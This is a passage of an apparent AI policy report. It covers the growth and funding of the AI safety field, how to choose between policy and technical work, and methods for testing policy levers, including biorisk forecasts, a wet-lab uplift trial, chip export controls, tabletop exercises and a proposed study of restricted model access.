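In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, including policy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so non-technical work grew much faster, though from a smaller base.

Funding has grown faster still. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). One grant of $160 million supports Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AISI, has raised £27 million with its partners and announced its first 60 grants.

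Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists expected donations from 13 funders totaling about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $570 million in 2025. The totals omit most of what companies spend on their own models, count some grants twice, and do not separate technical from policy work. One funder with a clearer interest in policy, the Astralis Foundation, planned to provide about $100 million. It supports governance work in Europe and cooperation with Asia.

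More funding does not immediately produce more research. Coefficient Giving says that it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on its impact. An experienced person who changes fields may matter more than another grant. Policy organisations also have to be more careful than technical research groups about whose money they take. OpenAI can contribute £5.6 million to alignment research without much difficulty, but a group that advises governments on how to regulate OpenAI would lose credibility if it accepted that much from the company.

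These staff numbers can be roughly compared with the effect of a particular law. Lifland estimates that a compulsory 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If full automation is otherwise 12 months away, the delay is equivalent to a 17% increase in the speed of alignment research, or about 100 more researchers in a field of 600. A year-long campaign by 20 people would then match what they could do as researchers if it had a 20% chance of securing the law in time. If research speed grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, matching the law would take nearly 220 more researchers, and the campaign would need only about a 10% chance of success.

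Both fields are probably far too small. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases its estimate of worthwhile spending on the value US agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per person.

Jones's main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, of which spending could eliminate at most half. Spending a full year's output would eliminate half of that avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third. These calculations exclude any benefit to future generations.

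Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US output at more than $310 billion a year, about 170 times the expected donations on Manifund's list. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a higher figure, at least 10% of consumption every year, for risk estimates near the bottom of the range that AI experts give. But their figure is what society would pay to remove the risk completely, while Jones allows for spending that works only partly.

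Jones's result depends heavily on that allowance. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the main example, the best amount would be zero. The estimate supports spending much more in total, but it doesn't show how to divide the money between alignment research and policy work, because nobody knows how effective either is. It does give a rough limit for the cost of a slowdown. A delay that costs the economy 1% of its output is worth about as much as spending that amount on research, if both reduce the risk equally.

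### When to choose which

Policy work is the better choice when the main danger is misuse. It is also better when a threshold is close and an intervention could be ready in time, because delaying the threshold by even a month then extends the remaining time by a large fraction. The case for policy work is stronger if companies are racing so closely that they would use safety gains to develop AI faster, or if they already have good safety methods they are not using.

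Technical research deserves priority when loss of control is the main danger, the threshold is several years away and the remaining problems look solvable. A few months of delay would then add little, while researchers trained now would have years to contribute. Research is also the better choice when no government is willing to act, although a few people should still draft laws and build verification tools in case that changes. If a government has already secured a long slowdown, the main obstacle to research becomes a shortage of researchers, test models and compute, and further funding should go to those.

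If alignment may take decades, neither more researchers nor a domestic slowdown is enough, and political effort should go towards an international limit. An individual's choice will often depend on ability. An engineer who can design tests that models do not recognise as tests should probably do that, while a lawyer who can write an enforceable waiting period would be more useful to a legislature than to a laboratory. A funder can support both kinds of work, and should give the next grant to whichever has good people in need of funding.

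## Testing whether a policy lever works

Governments choose among policy levers largely by guessing how much each would reduce risk. The usual way to test a policy is to apply it in some places and not in others, then compare how often the harm occurs. This is impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened, but researchers can still test most of the steps by which a lever is supposed to work. A lever can fail at any of these steps.

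### Seven questions about a lever

| Question | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger track the danger? | People using models that reach the threshold do much better at a realistic version of the harmful task | Models reach the threshold without making anyone more capable, or stay below it and still help |
| Can the lever be in force in time? | A timed rehearsal finishes well within the time that forecasters expect to have | Officials discover during the rehearsal that they lack authority or staff |
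| Does it lower risk compared with what would have happened anyway? | Dangerous abilities are rarer among people subject to the lever than in a similar group without it | An open-weight model gives the same help, or companies would have taken the same precautions unasked |
| Does it survive evasion? | Skilled testers try to break the rule, and inspectors catch them | Evaders find a route that the rule does not cover |
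| Are its costs and side effects bearable? | Legitimate users lose little compared with the harm prevented | Rivals build substitutes that nobody can monitor |
| Can governments reverse it? | Officials have lifted a similar measure without a jump in risk | Agencies or companies come to depend on it and resist its removal |
| Does it help alignment research, or at least not hinder it? | Researchers keep their compute and their access to models | The rule stops safety experiments or shuts out people who could fix a faulty model |

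A costly lever may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. But if people can get the same dangerous help from an open-weight model, restricting a frontier model achieves nothing, even if it costs little. Reversibility matters partly because governments can act on weaker evidence if they can undo a mistake.

### Forecasts of biological risk

Researchers can ask experts to estimate a risk with and without a policy lever in place. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of this kind, with 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

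| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but companies protect their models against jailbreaks and the law requires screening of DNA orders and customers | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected these safeguards to remove about 90% of the risk that AI added. If they are right, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. US agencies value preventing a death at $10 million, so this benefit would be worth at least $8.5 billion a year, which a government could compare with the cost of the safeguards. But the estimate covers a package of measures, so it does not show how much DNA screening would achieve alone. To find out, researchers would have to ask experts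 about each measure separately and in combination.

Conditional forecasts can also be badly wrong. Most participants thought AI would not match the best virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

### Checking the forecasts in a laboratory

The same institute then compared forecasters' predictions with the results of the trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work with or without AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the production of a virus. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use leading models from three companies, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

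Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could probably have detected a rise from 5% to 25%, but detecting a rise to 10% would have taken about 430 people in each group. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate on a typical task was most likely about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through nearly every procedure. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a modest one.

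In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these results with predictions from 77 forecasters. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to finish, about five times the actual figure. Virologists expected 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16%.

The forecasters in these two studies underestimated how soon AI would master a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of digital tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A threshold based on digital tests may therefore give a useful early warning, but it can greatly overstate what people can do in a laboratory.

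Forecasts are still useful for deciding in advance how to react to a result. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a major outbreak if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% with that result. When 65 of the forecasters learned the actual result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

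### Chip export controls as a natural experiment

A natural experiment uses a policy change that researchers did not arrange. For example, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later tightened the rules. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. This gap does not show that the controls worked, because nobody can observe how large it would have been without them.

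Experts therefore draw different conclusions about the chip export controls on China. The Council on Foreign Relations sees the limited output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, as evidence that the controls are working. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that their main effect has been to speed up China's adoption of its own equipment. Both could be right, since China can replace foreign suppliers faster and still have too few chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

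Evasion has weakened the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling has been detected.

In April 2025 the United States government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Reported smuggling over the next three months exceeded $1 billion. The government lifted the requirement in July, which should have let researchers see whether smuggling fell again. But China then restricted H20 imports, so researchers could not separate the effects of the two governments' policies.

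Controls may also have encouraged open-weight models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often developers copied public code for language models around major US policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The American projects serve as a comparison group because worldwide interest in new models should affect both. The extra rise of 0.131 is consistent with developers turning to open models when they fear losing access to foreign technology. But the Chinese government was also promoting open-source AI, so the paper claims only an association.

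A stronger study would compare Chinese companies that stockpiled chips before a new rule with similar companies that did not. If both groups progressed equally fast afterwards, the rule probably had little effect in that period.

### Tabletop exercises and drills

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a simulated crisis. Girven reports that RAND has run 52 sessions using nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one scenario, in which participants played members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran similar exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026).

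Such exercises can expose disagreements that would slow a real response. In another RAND scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Officials could agree on a definition before a crisis so that they don't have to argue about it during one.

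RAND's sessions cannot measure how long an emergency stop takes, because they last two hours and nobody shuts anything down. An agency could measure this with a drill in which it orders a company, without warning, to stop a harmless test model running in several data centres, and records the time until the last copy stops. After the order against Fable and Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic took a few hours to remove customers' access, but this did not test whether the company could stop copies running internally.

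### Planting violations for inspectors to find

To learn whether a rule withstands evasion, a government has to let skilled people try to evade it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries, and stop banned buyers from renting equivalent compute. The controls provide none of these abilities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods the United States could introduce in about a year to check where chips are, who uses them and for what.

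Ordinary inspections already provide some evidence. Epoch AI cites reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved in court that the others went to China. The case shows that a physical count can reveal a discrepancy in the records, but not how many similar discrepancies inspectors miss.

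Testers can plant violations to estimate what share inspectors catch. Epoch AI considers it plausible that authorities and journalists have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of diverted compute. If a government secretly arranged 50 realistic diversions and its inspectors caught 13, the detection rate for such cases would probably be between 16% and 40%, a much narrower range. The result would apply only to the methods the testers tried, so each round should use new testers and reward them for evading detection.

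IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to build hardware testbeds, hold prize competitions and construct a fully verifiable data centre. The testbeds and data centre would also be good places to test treaty inspections. One team could hide a training run among ordinary customer work while inspectors from another organisation looked for it with the access a treaty would give them.

### Historical comparisons

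The closest precedent for a pause in dangerous research is probably the US government's pause on federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. The government imposed the pause in October 2014 and lifted it in December 2017, after adopting a process for reviewing such experiments.

This shows that a government can stop and later resume a line of research, although writing the conditions for resuming may take years. It's weaker evidence that a government could do the same with frontier AI, because companies pay for most of that research. A funding pause also does not stop work at privately funded or foreign laboratories.

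The absence of a disaster also doesn't show that the pause reduced risk. If the experiments had a 1% chance of causing an outbreak each year, there was a 97% chance of no outbreak in three years even without a pause. Better measures would be how many risky experiments stopped, how many moved elsewhere, and how much useful research the pause delayed.

American Action Forum, a think tank, concludes that Cold War export controls delayed the technological development of America's adversaries but did not stop them from acquiring the technology. That supports using chip controls to gain time but not relying on them indefinitely.

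Historical comparisons are easy to cherry-pick, so researchers should decide which kinds of cases to include before looking at how those cases ended. They should also include pauses that collapsed.

### A pilot of capability-based planning

Governments can also test a whole set of levers against many possible crises. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, adapt a defence planning method in which governments work out what they must be able to do, without first predicting which crisis will occur. They cite the UK, where influenza topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020 but the government did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as with COVID-19.

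The pilot covered loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each risk, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun improving itself. When several scenarios fitted, the researchers preferred the most severe. The paper gives the size of the resulting library as 28 scenarios in one place and 29 in another.

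Choosing scenarios this way makes any bias easier to see. In an earlier US exercise, 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities officials thought they needed.

The researchers then listed 65 things a government might need to do, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. They rated 13 of these government capabilities against the scenarios and wrote down their reasons before giving a score.

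| Criterion | Rating | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes or no | Does the scenario create a need for it? |
| Deployable | Yes or no | Could a competent government improvise it in time? |
| Necessary | Yes or no | Would the response fail without it? |
| Effectiveness | 1 to 3 | How much would it improve the outcome? |
| Externalities | 1 to 3 | How much harm would its use cause? |

Finally, they ranked those 13 capabilities under five decision rules. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability would help without causing severe harm. Other rules count only capabilities with no substitute, or only the worst scenarios.

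Coordination is useful in many crises, but it is less likely than containing deployment to end one. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one that counted only decisive measures. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share.

The pilot also suggests that a government would be less able to improvise a response to loss of control or concentration of power than to biological threats or cyberattacks. The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but less than 40% for the other two. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response would fail if any one of 12 capabilities was missing, so a government that prepared 11 of them might be little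 better off than one that prepared none.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and each of those at most twice. They did the rating themselves, without a large panel of experts, and many scores are informed guesses about things no state has done. A different team might also choose different scenarios, and the mix affects the ranking even though no scenario has a formal weight.

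The agreement between the rules is also less surprising given that four of the five require a capability to be at least partly effective, and so tend to select the same ones. The rule with a stricter requirement produced a different order. Still, governments should name a lead institution for each type of crisis now. This recommendation needs little further evidence because following it costs little.

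### How much evidence to demand before acting

Legislators often have to decide before anyone has done such tests. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argue that evidence of AI risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They wrote during the dispute over California's SB 1047 and warned that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators don't understand the risks. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Until then, they support more transparency, early-warning tests and a plan that matches possible developments to policy responses.

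Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no past record of an unprecedented disaster. Space shuttle engineers had nine successful launches to reassure them before the Challenger disaster in 1986. Industries facing regulation also have a reason to keep asking for more proof, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did for decades. Casper and colleagues criticise Bommasani's article for omitting the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors, though the article later added a general notice that some affiliations were missing.

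"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register models, document shutdown procedures or report incidents. The paper treats weak evidence as a reason to adopt these rules sooner, because they produce the missing information with a fairly light burden. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 such measures and the United States one.

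Both groups want more transparency and accept that some restrictions need strong evidence. They differ mainly on how much risk to accept while that evidence is missing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broad view of what counts as evidence, because the science of AI evaluation is too immature to meet the standards of evidence used in medicine.

A simple calculation shows when waiting for a study is worthwhile. Suppose a law has an even chance of working and would remove 40% of a risk if it does. A six-month study would settle whether it works, but waiting for the study would lower the chance that the law is ready in time from 70% to 50%. Acting now reduces the risk by 14% on average, and the government bears the law's costs whether or not it works. Waiting reduces the risk by 10% on average, but the government avoids those costs if the study finds the law would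 fail.

Waiting is then better only if the law would cost more than 8% of the expected harm from the danger. Few reporting duties would cost that much, but a long halt to development might. The government could also draft the law during the study and abandon it if the result is bad, which would avoid most of the delay.

IFP applies similar reasoning to early action. It favours measures that have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks turn out to be small, do not disadvantage careful companies, and do not create an agency likely to misuse its powers.

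### A study of restricted access

Suppose a government is deciding whether to require developers to give only vetted users access to a new frontier model's full biological abilities. The study below adapts Hong and colleagues' design to measure what that restriction would achieve.

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Participants | 600 people with basic university training in biology |
| Comparison | Everyone has the internet and the best open-weight model. A third have nothing more, a third also have the frontier model with its public safeguards, and a third have it without biological safeguards |
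| Task | The same three core tasks, using a harmless virus |
| Main measure | Share of each group that completes all three tasks, as judged by assessors who do not know who had which model |
| Duration | Two weeks of safety training, eight weeks in the laboratory and four weeks of analysis |
| Cost to legitimate users | Share of ordinary requests from 50 working biologists that the safeguards block |

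Giving everyone an open-weight model is the most important change from the earlier trial. A malicious user could download one anyway, so a comparison with internet access alone would overstate how much the restriction prevents. Participants should have some training because the threshold for known weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, who may also benefit more from AI than complete novices.

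The developer would have to set its safeguards to treat the harmless virus as a forbidden one. Otherwise the safeguards might not activate, and researchers would wrongly conclude that they don't work. Participants should also be allowed to try to bypass the safeguards, and be paid a bonus for completing the tasks.

With 200 people in each group, the study would have more than an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%, even after correcting for several comparisons. People with some training may succeed more often than novices, which would make a difference of the same size harder to detect. If 20% of the comparison group succeeded, detecting a rise to 30% would take at least 290 people in each group, so a small pilot should check the comparison group's success rate.

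The result is useful only while access is still restricted, so speed matters. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. A delay that long would use up most of an eight-month adaptation buffer. The government should therefore arrange laboratories, ethical approval and volunteers before the model exists. Four laboratories working in parallel could then produce a result in 14 weeks, if each randomly assigns its own participants to the three groups.

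| Success with open-weight model only | With safeguarded frontier model | With unrestricted frontier model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 15% | Require the restriction, and repeat the study when a better open-weight model appears |
| 5% | 15% | 15% | Require stronger safeguards before public release |
| 15% | 15% | 15% | Drop the restriction and spend the money on DNA screening and other defences |
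| 5% | 5% | 5% | Do not legislate on this evidence; test the next model |

The last result would not rule out a small effect. If two groups both had a 5% success rate, the true difference between them could plausibly be as large as four percentage points. Before the study begins, the government should ask forecasters how much each result would change their estimates of epidemic risk, and publish the decision table so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the results.
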